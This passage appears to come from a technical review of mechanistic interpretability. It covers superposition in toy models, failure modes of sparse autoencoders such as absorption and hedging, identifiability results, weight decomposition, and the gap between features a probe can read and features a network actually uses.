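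Low reconstruction error doesn't prove that the columns of $D$ are the feature directions. In a plane, four ReLU latents that point up, down, left and right reconstruct every possible $h$ exactly, whatever the features are, and so do the same four latents rotated by 45 degrees. If the true features lie along the axes, none of the rotated latents points in a feature's direction, even though the error is zero. The sparsity penalty is higher for the rotated latents, because a single feature with value 1 activates two of them at 0.71 each, for a total of 1.41 instead of 1.

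Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the general condition for data so sparse that features appear one at a time. Leaving out biases, the reconstruction error is zero exactly when

$$W_i = D\,\sigma(E\,W_i) \quad \text{for every feature } i.$$

When an autoencoder has more latents than there are features, many solutions are possible. In one experiment with four known directions, a trained autoencoder reached almost zero error, although its encoder and decoder directions matched none of the four.

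### Latents that stand for combinations

The sparsity penalty therefore has to select the right solution, but it sometimes selects a different one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Composed Features in Small Toy Models*, Anders and colleagues (2024) trained the standard toy model with two hidden dimensions on four features, which we can think of as two colours and two shapes. Every input contained exactly one colour and one shape. The toy model stored the colours as one antipodal pair and the shapes as another, perpendicular to the first, as it does with other anticorrelated features. Sparse autoencoders trained on its hidden activations mostly learned the diagonals between these directions, so each latent stood for a combination such as "red square".

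The $\ell_1$ penalty explains much of this. The table gives the average sum of the latents when four unit directions, along either the original features or the diagonals, reconstruct $h$ exactly.

| Inputs | Penalty, original directions | Penalty, diagonals | What training found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour and one shape, with equal values | 1.00 | 0.71 | mostly diagonals |
| One colour and one shape, with independent values | 1.00 | 0.94 | almost always diagonals |
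| A single feature in 75% of inputs, otherwise a pair with independent values | 0.63 | 0.77 | original directions more often, but not reliably |

When the values are equal, all the data lie on the diagonals. A commenter on the post argued that the diagonals are the real features in that case, and Anders agreed.

When the values are independent, the autoencoder's training data determine the original directions, because $h$ is spread evenly over a square and its two coordinates are statistically independent only when measured along the square's sides. The $\ell_1$ penalty, however, favours the diagonals. Another commenter argued that the data contain no information about the original choice of directions, which would be true if $h$ formed a round Gaussian cloud.

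In the last row the penalty favours the original directions, so it can't explain the remaining failures. One commenter noted that many of the autoencoders in the first experiment hadn't found the best solution to their training objective. Anders and colleagues also tried penalising latents for pointing in similar directions, but this didn't help in this model.

### Splitting and absorption

An autoencoder with more latents than features can also split one feature across several latents. For example, suppose two on-off features have directions $W_1$ and $W_2$ at right angles, each with its own latent, and a third latent has the decoder direction $(W_1 + W_2)/\sqrt2$. When both features are on, the third latent can replace the other two, which lowers the penalty from 2 to 1.41. Feature 1 then activates one latent when it occurs alone and another when it occurs with feature 2.

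Researchers call such a division feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give an example from a sparse autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 2B, where one latent responded to words starting with a lowercase "l" and another to those starting with a capital "L". They don't consider this a serious problem, since both latents are easy to recognise.

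Feature absorption is harder to notice. To study it, Chanin and colleagues used four features with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions, and an autoencoder with four latents. Active features always had the value 1. Feature 0 was active in 25% of the samples and the other three in 5% each. When all four were independent, the autoencoder recovered every direction.

Chanin and colleagues then made feature 1 occur only together with feature 0, as "short" occurs only together with "starts with S". This produced the pair of latents from the earlier example of absorption. The latent for feature 0 did not activate on the fifth of its samples that also contained feature 1, and the latent for feature 1 output the sum of both directions. This wouldn't work for independent features, because the latent for feature 1 would output feature 0's direction on samples that don't contain feature 0.

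A latent of this kind can look like a good detector of a general property but fail on particular cases. In a Gemma 2 autoencoder, a latent for words starting with "S" did not activate on the word "short", and a latent for "short" contributed the first-letter direction instead. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

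### Hedging, and the trade-off with width

A narrower autoencoder doesn't solve the problem, because with too few latents it mixes correlated features. In the single-latent experiment in *Feature Hedging*, the two features had perpendicular directions. Feature 1 was active in 25% of the samples, and feature 2 was active in a fifth of those samples and no others. The latent aligned mostly with feature 1, but its cosine with feature 2 was about a quarter as large as its cosine with feature 1.

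A short calculation gives nearly the same figure. If the latent reads and writes along one unit direction $\ell$, without biases, its squared error is the average of $\lVert h \rVert^2 - (\ell \cdot h)^2$. The best $\ell$ contains 0.24 units of feature 2 for every unit of feature 1. Its error is 0.038, compared with 0.050 for a latent that follows feature 1 alone. Even a perfect optimiser would therefore not choose the direction of feature 1 alone, which is the correct one.

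A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help here, since the mixed latent is active no more often than the correct one. It did help when the features were loosely correlated. With feature 2 present in 20% of the samples that contained feature 1 and in 10% of the others, an $\ell_1$ weight of 0.1 removed the hedging, while a weight of 0.001 did not. Two latents were also enough to recover both features in the loosely correlated case. When one feature implies the other, though, adding a second latent replaces hedging with absorption.

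Matryoshka autoencoders are one proposed remedy for absorption. They add up the losses of nested groups of latents, so the first few latents must reconstruct $h$ on their own. A latent for a general feature in the innermost group then can't depend on a more specific latent outside the group. But each inner group is a narrow autoencoder, so it hedges. *Feature Hedging* reports that adjusting the weights of the nested losses balances absorption and hedging better but eliminates neither. In tests on language models, hedging declined as autoencoder width increased from 128 to 65,536 latents, but never reached zero.

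### What the theory guarantees

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, look for the conditions under which the best autoencoder recovers the true features. They study a tied one without biases, $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Eh)$ and $\hat h = E^Tz$, trained only to reconstruct $h$. When the columns of $W$ form antipodal pairs or polygons, they state, $E = W^T$ is an optimal solution. The latents are then

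$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^TWx),$$

which is the output of the toy model itself without its bias, so they contain the same errors. With the columns $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, the input $(0.5, 1.0, 0.8)$ gives the latents $(0.5, 0.2, 0)$, and the strongest feature now looks weaker than the first. In the triangle, $(0.7, 0.5, 0.3)$ becomes $(0.3, 0, 0)$. Cui and colleagues call these effects shrinking and vanishing. In both examples the latents have the right directions and the wrong values, so this is a failure of decoding, and the features have still been identified.

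They also state that $E = W^T$ is the only solution, up to reordering the latents, when the data become extremely sparse, no two columns of $W$ have a positive dot product, and there is one latent per feature. Neither statement holds in general for the loss they define, because that loss has no sparsity penalty. For two antipodal pairs in a plane, four latents rotated by 45 degrees also reconstruct every $h$ exactly, at any sparsity. For the triangle, four latents along the positive and negative axes give a lower loss than $W^T$, which makes errors when two features are active.

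Limiting the number of active latents removes the first of these counterexamples. If only one latent may be active, a diagonal latent can't reconstruct an activation that lies on an axis. Uniqueness has to come from this kind of restriction, since reconstruction alone doesn't provide it.

To compensate for data that aren't sparse enough, Cui and colleagues weight the reconstruction error of each coordinate of $h$ by that coordinate's variance. They reason that coordinates with more variance mix fewer features. In synthetic tests, this brought the latents closer to the true feature values when sparsity was low. On the small language model Pythia-160M, the stronger of two weightings raised an automated interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points across the layers. However, the weights depend on the choice of axes, which is arbitrary in the toy model's hidden layer.

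Training may not reach the best solution, even when that solution is correct. Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular features and two latents. One latent responds to both features and outputs their average, and the other never activates. Within this pattern of activity, changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't reduce the error, so training can get stuck. They prove that such a trap exists for every way of dividing the features into groups that share a latent, as long as some encoder can produce the grouping. Restarting inactive latents during training is a common fix, and it lowered the final loss of an autoencoder they trained on Llama 3.1 8B.

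Their own remedy, feature anchoring, pulls some latents towards directions the researcher already knows. They tested it on 1,000 synthetic features in 768 dimensions and counted a feature as found if its similarity to the closest latent exceeded 0.95. Anchoring mattered far less than the choice of activation function. Among the features that weren't used as anchors, a TopK autoencoder found 84.9% without anchoring and 87.6% with it, while a plain ReLU autoencoder found none either way.

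*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, two sparse autoencoders that both reconstruct the data to within a small error must have nearly the same directions and latents, apart from order and sign. One condition is that the latents active on a sample have the values that minimise the squared error. Another is that the values of each group of active latents vary in as many independent ways as the group has members. The on-off data in the absorption experiment don't meet the second condition, because two features that are both on always produce the same point. If their strengths varied independently, a single absorbing latent could not reconstruct all the samples that contain both.

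The theorem compares two autoencoders, so their agreement is evidence about the true features only if the true directions and values also satisfy the theorem's conditions.

### Random directions as a baseline

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of autoencoder on a larger synthetic problem. The problem had 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. Each autoencoder had 3,200 latents and the correct number of active ones. This problem is close to the limit, because the rough compressed-sensing formula gives a required width of about 100 for 20 active features out of 3,200.

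When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance of $h$ but found almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine above 0.8 with any latent. The TopK autoencoder found 99.9% of the directions, so the samples contained enough information to identify them.

When some features were much more common than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7 to 9%, mainly the most common ones. Missing a rare feature adds little to the average error.

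Real language models come with no list of true feature directions, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with deliberately restricted ones, mostly on activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. In one restricted version, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This version scored close to the normal one on standard measures. With JumpReLU latents, its explained variance was 0.79, compared with 0.85 for the normal version. With BatchTopK latents, its interpretability score was 0.88, compared with 0.90. It matched or exceeded the normal version in a test that edits one fact about a subject without changing others.

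A "barely moved" latent can still have learned a good deal about a feature. A cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction lets it turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to it at the start. By chance, the best of 73,728 random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions would reach only about 0.09.

Decoders with completely fixed random directions are a cleaner test. They did clearly worse on two measures, explaining 58% of the variance and scoring 0.57 to 0.62 on fact editing, against 0.72 to 0.74. But in a test that uses the single best latent to detect a concept, they equalled the trained version at one sparsity level, where both scored 0.70. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a given concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

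### Decomposing the weights

The weights provide information that the activations lack. The toy model's decoder contains $W^T$, so its weights can be used to distinguish "cat" from "car" even when the features are Gaussian and the activations aren't enough. In a larger network, the difficulty is dividing the weights into meaningful parts.

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

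$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^T.$$

The vector $V_c$ reads from the input of the matrix and $U_c$ writes to its output. In the toy model, the piece for feature $i$ should have $W_i$ in column $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Many other sets of pieces add up to the same $W$, so the method looks for a set that uses as few pieces as possible on each input.

For each input, a small network assigns every piece an importance between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, runs the model with these altered weights, and compares the result with the original output. The method can weaken a piece with importance 0 by any amount, so the output stays correct only if the model can process that input without the piece. Training penalises changes in the output, high importances, and any difference between the sum of the pieces and the original weights.

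This favours the columns. Two pieces are enough to write the pentagon's $W$, but nearly every non-empty input then needs both. If each feature is active 5% of the time, that averages about 0.45 pieces per input, compared with 0.25 for five separate columns. The advantage depends on sparsity, as in sparse coding, and disappears when most features are active together.

In a toy model with five features and two dimensions, the method used five of its 20 available pieces, one for each column. It also recovered the 40 columns of a model with ten dimensions. In both models, the average cosine between the recovered and true columns was 1.000, and the recovered lengths were right to within about 1%. An earlier method of the same kind made the columns about 10% too short.

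A further test inserted an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, between the encoder and the decoder. A sparse dictionary could divide such a layer into ever finer latents. But the weight pieces must add up to the original matrix, and in the small model the method found only two for the identity, which has rank two.

This success doesn't solve the problem of hidden $x$ and $W$, because the method receives the weights and the inputs, and in the toy model each input coordinate is already a feature. The experiments show that the method gives the right answer where the answer is known. They also show that it can be sensitive to the strength of its penalty on importance. In a different toy model, which computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, a penalty that was too weak or too strong produced the wrong pieces. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* lists scaling to larger models and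 grouping pieces that belong together as open problems.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

In *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue for using the weights even if sparse autoencoders worked perfectly. A method that uses only $h$ searches for patterns that describe the activations well, but the later layers may use other patterns or make no use of the ones it finds.

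Suppose a network receives two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but processes them independently. The curve will be visible in the activations even though the network's computation doesn't depend on it. Or suppose ten neurons together approximate $x^2$. The next layer reads one direction in their ten-dimensional space, but nothing in the activations distinguishes that direction from the others.

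Their third example has the same structure as the experiment of Anders and colleagues. An activation space contains red and blue squares and circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. Training a sparse autoencoder favours four latents, one for each combination, because then only one is active at a time instead of two. But separate latents are sparser when three features from each of two groups are active at once, since using one latent per pair takes nine active latents and using one per feature takes six.

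One commenter on the post objected that a method could detect from the activations that the space divides into colour and shape. Chughtai and Bushnaq replied that this wouldn't show whether the model uses the division. Another commenter thought a latent for "red square" would be useful to a human reader even if the model works with "red" and "square". The reply was that the same defence would justify reading the raw neurons, since every feature is also some combination of neurons. Chughtai and Bushnaq accepted that their argument isn't conclusive, which is why the title includes "may".

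Suppose we attach two different output layers to the square of activations from the colour and shape experiment. One outputs the colour and the shape, and the other scores each of the four combinations. Both networks produce the same samples of $h$, so no analysis of those samples can show which network produced them.

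## Is a feature represented if the network never uses it?

An observer can apply any decoder to $h$, but the network processes $h$ only through its later weights. A feature that an observer can read from $h$ may therefore have no effect on the output.

In the tied autoencoder this difference hardly matters. The autoencoder has an output for every feature, so any feature with a non-zero column changes at least its own output before the ReLU. The difference can matter when the network has a different task. In the earlier example of two columns at 60 degrees, suppose we replace the decoder with a single output, $y = v_1 \cdot h$, where $v_1$ is the readout that isolates feature 1. An observer can still recover feature 2 exactly from $h$, but adding any multiple of $W_2$ to $h$ doesn't change $y$.

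*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as a general problem for probing. A probe detects that activity correlates with something upstream, but not whether the network uses that activity downstream. Conversely, Shi and colleagues note that a later layer may use a feature without reconstructing its value accurately. In the merged pair, for example, the two outputs depend on both features but do not indicate which is stronger.

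### Every AND in a random network

A network can make a property readable without any training. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) feed $n$ on-off features, at most $k$ of them on at once, into a layer of $m$ ReLU neurons with random normal weights and no biases. They state that, with high probability, each pair of features has a linear readout that gives their logical AND to within $\varepsilon$. For a fixed $k$, the required width $m$ is about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times a power of $\log n$. With 1,000 features, a wide enough random layer makes the ANDs of all 499,500 pairs readable.

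The readout for features 1 and 2 takes the average activation of the neurons whose weights from the two features have the same sign and subtracts the average activation of the neurons whose weights have opposite signs. Suppose the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and no other feature is on.

| Features on | Average, same signs | Average, opposite signs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
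| one | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

When both features are on, their weights reinforce each other in neurons where they have the same sign and partly cancel in neurons where they have opposite signs. Multiplying the difference in mean activation between these two groups of neurons by 2.14 gives 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise, with a random error of about 0.1 for 1,000 neurons. Other active features shrink the difference. With a third feature on, the difference is 0.34 and the same readout gives 0.72. This is still easy to tell from 0, but getting 1 requires adjusting the multiplier for the number of active features.

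No later layer uses these ANDs. Hänni and colleagues therefore warn that a successful probe may be weak evidence of use, even if its direction explains 80% of the variance, and that a network may not use all the features that sparse autoencoders find. However, they construct the readout from the weights in their proof, which doesn't show how much data a probe would need to find it.

Hänni and colleagues also show that readable features can be useless to the next layer. Even if a flat boundary separates each of two features, there may be no ReLU layer that makes their AND separable, because activations can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. Hänni and colleagues therefore require the readout to stay within $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1 on every input. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies the same all-pairs task and adds a trainable readout layer to stand in for either a linear probe or later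 layers that need many of the ANDs. A probe and a later layer can apply the same linear map to the activations, so the map's success doesn't show that the network contains it.

### The XORs in a language model

The XOR of two on-off features $a$ and $b$ is true when exactly one of them is on. It equals $a + b - 2(a \text{ AND } b)$, so a layer that makes $a$, $b$ and their AND readable makes the XOR readable too. In the random layer, a typical weight in the XOR readout is about 3.7 times as large as one in the readout of a single feature, so training a probe with a penalty on large weights will make it read the single feature rather than the XOR if both fit the data.

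In the toy model, no linear readout can compute the XOR of two on-off features. Since $h$ is a sum of columns, their four combinations lie at the corners of a parallelogram, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. But if one corner moves out of the plane, even slightly, a linear readout can split the four points into any two groups. Any systematic departure from addition can therefore make the XOR readable, if noise doesn't hide it.

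In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) set out to refute the claim that language models represent such XORs. The experiment used statements about cities, some of them negated, each with "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front. Marks trained a linear probe on a middle layer of Llama 2 13B to detect whether the input either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. The probe was perfectly or almost perfectly accurate, though the model has no obvious reason to compute this combination. Marks found the result alarming because $N$ features have exponentially many XORs.

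Readers who replied reported less clear results. A probe for the XOR can score 75% by detecting whether at least one of the two features is on. One reader combined the Alice prefix with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in another model, and probes scored above 90% on each feature but no more than 75% on the XOR. Another found that probes on the small model Pythia-70M exceeded 75% only in the last layer at one point in training. Marks's data had only 3,000 statements for 5,120 dimensions, and some of the control probes scored below chance. Marks reran the experiments with 10,000 texts to check that this problem went away.

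Hänni and colleagues suggest that their theorem could explain the XORs. One of Marks's controls counts against the simplest form of that explanation, because the XOR probe no longer beat 75% accuracy after Marks shuffled the weights of Llama 2. In a reader's test with random ReLU networks, the XOR was readable only if the input contained many copies of each feature. Another suggestion was that a network computes $a$ slightly differently when $b$ is present, because the two share attention heads or neurons. That would move one corner out of the plane as a side effect of other computation.

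A third reply was that combining a property with "not" may help predict the next word. To tell whether the XOR is a side effect or a useful computation, someone would have to change it in the activations and observe the predictions, but these experiments only read it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a method that could help, adversarial probing, which removes information about a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations.

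### Absolute values on shared neurons

Elhage and colleagues also trained a toy model whose hidden neurons have to compute something. Active features lie between $-1$ and $1$, and the target is their absolute value. The network has separate weights for writing and reading:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x), \qquad y' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 h + b).$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are whole matrices, not columns. Two neurons are enough to compute the absolute value of one feature, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. With three features and six neurons, training produced this solution, up to a rescaling of the weights.

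Even in this simple solution, the hidden layer contains the sign of $x$, which the network doesn't use. If $x = -0.6$, the two neurons have activations $(0, 0.6)$, and if $x = 0.6$, they have $(0.6, 0)$. An observer can subtract the second activation from the first to recover $x$ with its sign. The network adds them, so the output is 0.6 in both cases.

In a model with 40 neurons and 100 features of decreasing importance, each neuron responded to one feature when the data were dense. When features were active 10% of the time, a few neurons responded to several. At 0.1%, all of them responded to many. Between these extremes, neurons for important features often responded to only one feature, while others were highly polysemantic. Many neurons had a large weight from one feature and small weights from others, so their strongest activations suggested a single meaning that did not fit their weaker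 activations.

Elhage and colleagues described one way neurons share such a computation. A neuron might have input weights $(2, -\tfrac12)$ from two features and output weights $(\tfrac12, 2)$ to their outputs. If only feature 2 is active, at $-1$, the activation is $\tfrac12$, which adds the correct 1 to output 2 and only 0.25 to output 1. If only feature 1 is active, at 1, the activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to output 1 but 4 to output 2. A second neuron strongly inhibits output 2 whenever feature 1 is positive, and the output ReLU sets the negative result to zero. The more damaging interference therefore affects only output 2, where the network can suppress it. When both features are active, the same inhibition can also suppress the correct output for feature 2.

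### One hundred functions on fifty neurons

In the absolute-value model, features of decreasing importance compete for neurons. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 equally important features. A fixed random matrix $E$ first embedded the features in 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection carried them past the neurons to the output.

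Without shared computation, the network could compute 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignore the other 50. An ignored feature has an average squared error of $1/6$ when active, so the average over all features is $1/12$. The trained network had a lower average error, apparently because it computed more functions than it had neurons. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation. They suspected that the solution might depend less on sparsity than would be expected for computation in superposition.

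Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. It delivers $E^T E x$ to the output instead of $x$, because random directions in 1,000 dimensions are only approximately perpendicular. The neurons therefore have to supply

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - E^T E.$$

The matrix $M$ mixes a little of every feature into the targets of the others, with entries of typical size 0.03.

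Bhagat and colleagues reproduced the original results by training a single ReLU layer directly on this target. Without mixing ($M = 0$), the advantage on sparse inputs disappeared. When they took a network trained with mixing and continued its training without it, the loss went straight back to $1/12$. As they increased the size of a random $M$ from zero, the loss fell until the entries were about 0.03 and then rose. The neurons read and wrote mostly within the 50 directions that matter most to the mixing.

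The result convincingly refutes the original comparison, but it doesn't fully explain the network. A hand-built solution that used only $M$ achieved a loss below $1/12$ but didn't match the trained network. The $1/12$ baseline is also exact only for $M = 0$, and Shi and colleagues point out that the loss curves come from single runs.

In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) returned to the task but removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Each feature was active 2% of the time. Under squared error, the network still computed half of the 100 features and ignored the rest. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well.

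Raising errors to a higher power in the loss penalises large errors more. Errors of 1 and 0 have nearly the same total squared error as two errors of 0.7 (1 and 0.98), but the fourth-power totals are 1 and 0.48. Every exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, spread the error evenly across features. The solution that ignores half the features had 28 times the trained network's fourth-power loss.

Each feature has large positive weights, about 0.34, to a set of five to seven neurons called its codeword, and weights of about $-0.02$ to the other neurons. Every neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. When a feature is positive, its codeword neurons become active and the ReLU sets most others to zero. The decoder is nearly a scaled pseudoinverse of the encoder, where the pseudoinverse is the linear map that comes closest to undoing a matrix. The outputs are too small, which limits how much an active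 feature leaks into the outputs of absent ones.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether the decoder uses these codewords. They took the activation sizes that one feature produced and placed them on the codeword neurons of another. For every pair with codewords of equal length, the largest output switched to the second feature. A probe only reads activations, so it could not have shown that the decoder uses the codewords.

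They then replaced the weights with three numbers: one for connections inside a codeword, one for connections outside it, and one for the scale of the decoder. This raised the loss by only 13%, though they don't fully understand the remaining variation in the weights. Hand-designed codewords with little overlap did about as well. The network is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, at least for this task and with a loss that punishes large errors.

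### Connections that exist only because directions overlap

The swap test shows that a hidden pattern affects the output, but that effect may serve no purpose. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies connections that arise only because a network stores its features in superposition. It treats the tied autoencoder as a small circuit whose task is to copy each feature to its own output. The overlap matrix $U = W^TW$ then contains the effective weights from features to outputs, and the copying task needs only the diagonal entries.

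In the triangle, every off-diagonal weight is $-0.5$. The input $(0.8, 0.4, 0)$ gives the output $(0.6, 0, 0)$. If we set the off-diagonal weights to zero, the output is $(0.8, 0.4, 0)$, which reproduces the input exactly. The connection from feature 2 to output 1 is real in the sense that changing feature 2 changes output 1, but it makes the output worse, and a network with room for every feature would not have it.

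Olah and colleagues consider two ways of separating such interference weights from real ones. One is to compare the observed weights with the ideal weights that a larger network without the bottleneck would learn. The other is to remove each weight and count it as real if the loss increases.

The two definitions can give different answers when features are correlated. In the bag-of-words model, the overlap between "December" and "Christmas" helps to reconstruct "Christmas". Removing it would raise the loss, so it is real under the second definition. A larger network could copy every word without it, so it is interference under the first.

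Olah and colleagues compared two networks, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, trained from different random starts. The real weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. The interference weights were also mostly small, so one could discard them by size. To test whether this always works, they trained a second model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, to compute a random sparse mixture of its inputs. In that model, real and interference weights overlapped in size.

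Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply to a large network. Olah and colleagues mention sparse dictionaries with tens of millions of features, which would have over $10^{14}$ possible connections. They therefore tried signs of a real weight that take less computation to check, such as the size of its average effect. They describe the work as very preliminary. They also aren't sure that researchers can ignore interference weights when studying a model's safety, since these weights affect the model's behavior and may contribute to adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that cause large errors).

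### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims people make about a feature by the evidence each one needs. The examples in the last column come from the toy models discussed so far.

| Claim | What someone has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Some decoder of $h$ beats a guess made without $h$ | A feature with a zero column that always occurs with a stored one |
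| Accessibility | A stated type of decoder reaches a chosen recovery score | The AND of two features in a wide enough random layer |
| Identification | Samples of $h$ yield the feature's direction | Two sparse features whose samples form two rays |
| Functional substitution | Replacing $h$ with a reconstruction preserves later behaviour | Four latents at right angles, rotated away from the features |
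| Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | The swapped codewords |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts results that nobody used to construct it | Hand-designed codewords, in part |

Meeting one level does not always mean meeting the earlier ones. For example, the four rotated latents preserve everything the network does without identifying any feature. The first claim is also weaker than its name suggests, since a feature with a zero column can satisfy it.

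The swapped codewords are stronger evidence than the designed ones because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could predict which output would win after a swap. The designed networks show that similar codes perform almost as well, but they don't explain the details of the trained code.

### Information, use and the possibility of error

Philosophers ask a related question about brains and machines. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three conditions for part of a network to represent a property of the input: its activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

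The information condition corresponds roughly to the first two of Shi and colleagues' six levels, and the use condition to the fifth, but none of the six levels covers error. The ANDs in a random layer and the sign in the absolute-value model both meet the information condition but fail the use condition.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true. Smoke, for example, can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one. Information in this sense can't be wrong, so a representation that can be wrong must do more than carry information. Other definitions of information allow error and permit a closer link between information and representation.

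The toy model makes errors of the required kind. In the rescaled pentagon, when the two neighbours of feature 1 are both 1 and every other feature is 0, the network outputs a positive value for feature 1 and zero for both neighbours.

In the toy model, the loss compares each output with one input coordinate, so the positive value for feature 1 counts as an error even if someone interprets the activation as "either feature 1 or both its neighbours". Nobody has written down the correct value for a hidden activation in a language model, so a researcher must argue for one reading of the activation before calling any case an error.

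Probes raise the same problem of interpretation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes meant to detect true statements that did badly on negated ones, even when their training data included other negated statements. They had probably learned something that only correlates with truth. On this account, a successful probe still shows that the activations carry correlational information, and the failure of every attempted probe is strong evidence that the information is absent. Those attempts have to include non-linear probes, as the antipodal pair shows.

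### The case for the weaker standard

For some practical questions, such as those about privacy, a feature should count as represented if it can be decoded, even if the network never uses it. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a speech model whose activations may reveal who is speaking. If they do, anyone who obtains them can identify the speaker, whether or not the model uses that information.

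There is also a theoretical reason to separate representation from use. In the example at the start, $y = v_1 \cdot h$ ignores feature 2. Adding a second output, $v_2 \cdot h$, makes the network use both features without changing $W$ or any hidden activation. Under a definition that requires use, $h$ would begin to represent feature 2 just because we added this output. Under the weaker definition, what $h$ represents depends only on the encoder, the data and the accepted decoders. This suits the toy model's original question of how many features fit in $m$ dimensions.

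If readability is enough, representation becomes very common. Even a random layer then represents hundreds of thousands of ANDs, and we learn little about how a trained network works from knowing that it represents some property. *Beyond Decodability* adds that the scores of different probes don't share a common scale, so we can't compare a speech model's scores for speaker identity and speech sounds to learn which contributes more to its activations. A probe for grammatical category may also succeed by recognising individual words.

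The choice of decoder depends on the standard. To find out how much information could leak from $h$, one should try the strongest decoder available, since a weak one may miss some of it. *Language Models as Models of Language* argues similarly for complex probes, provided that researchers include proper controls. To find out what the next layer could use, one should choose a decoder no stronger than that layer. Even then, a perfect score shows only that the layer could use the feature.

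## How far do the toy model's answers hold for trained networks?

Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons were likely to generalise to real networks, and perhaps a link to adversarial examples was too. They were much less certain about the geometric shapes and the sudden jumps during training.

*Toy Models of Superposition* takes its evidence about trained networks from observations of neurons. Many real networks have polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, often in the same layer as neurons that respond to only one. The image classifier InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features such as floppy ears are rarer than the edges that early layers detect. Neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic, perhaps because they distinguish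 rare cases such as "die" in English and "die" in German. These observations fit the toy model, which predicts more mixing when features are rarer, but neurons can also be polysemantic for other reasons.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with columns $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Each neuron responds to one feature. Turning both columns by 45 degrees gives $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$, so each neuron responds to both features. The columns are still at right angles, a linear readout recovers both features exactly, and each feature has a dimensionality of 1. Both neurons are therefore polysemantic without any superposition.

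Inferring from superposition that some neurons respond to more than one feature is safer than inferring superposition from such neurons. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, at least two features must share a neuron, because each represented feature's column in the weight matrix has a non-zero entry for at least one neuron.

Training can also mix features by accident. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, studied autoencoders with enough hidden neurons for each feature to have its own. Regularization (a training penalty) or noise in the neurons can push each feature towards a single neuron, and the random starting weights influence which one. Two features sometimes start out overlapping on the same neuron, and training then strengthens the overlap. If 100 features were each assigned to one of 1,000 neurons at random, we would expect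 about five pairs to share a neuron. With 4,950 neurons, we would still expect one pair. Adding neurons therefore reduces this mixing slowly, whereas superposition caused by a shortage of neurons should disappear once there are enough.

### Clean and mixed neurons in one layer

Superposition produces both kinds of neuron in the ten-feature, five-neuron variant with a ReLU on its hidden layer. Elhage and colleagues gave the features decreasing importance. For each result they displayed, they trained 1,000 models and kept the one with the lowest loss.

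| Probability that a feature is active | Clean neurons | Mixed neurons | What the mixed neurons store |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.5 or more | 5 | 0 | nothing |
| about 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 | three features |
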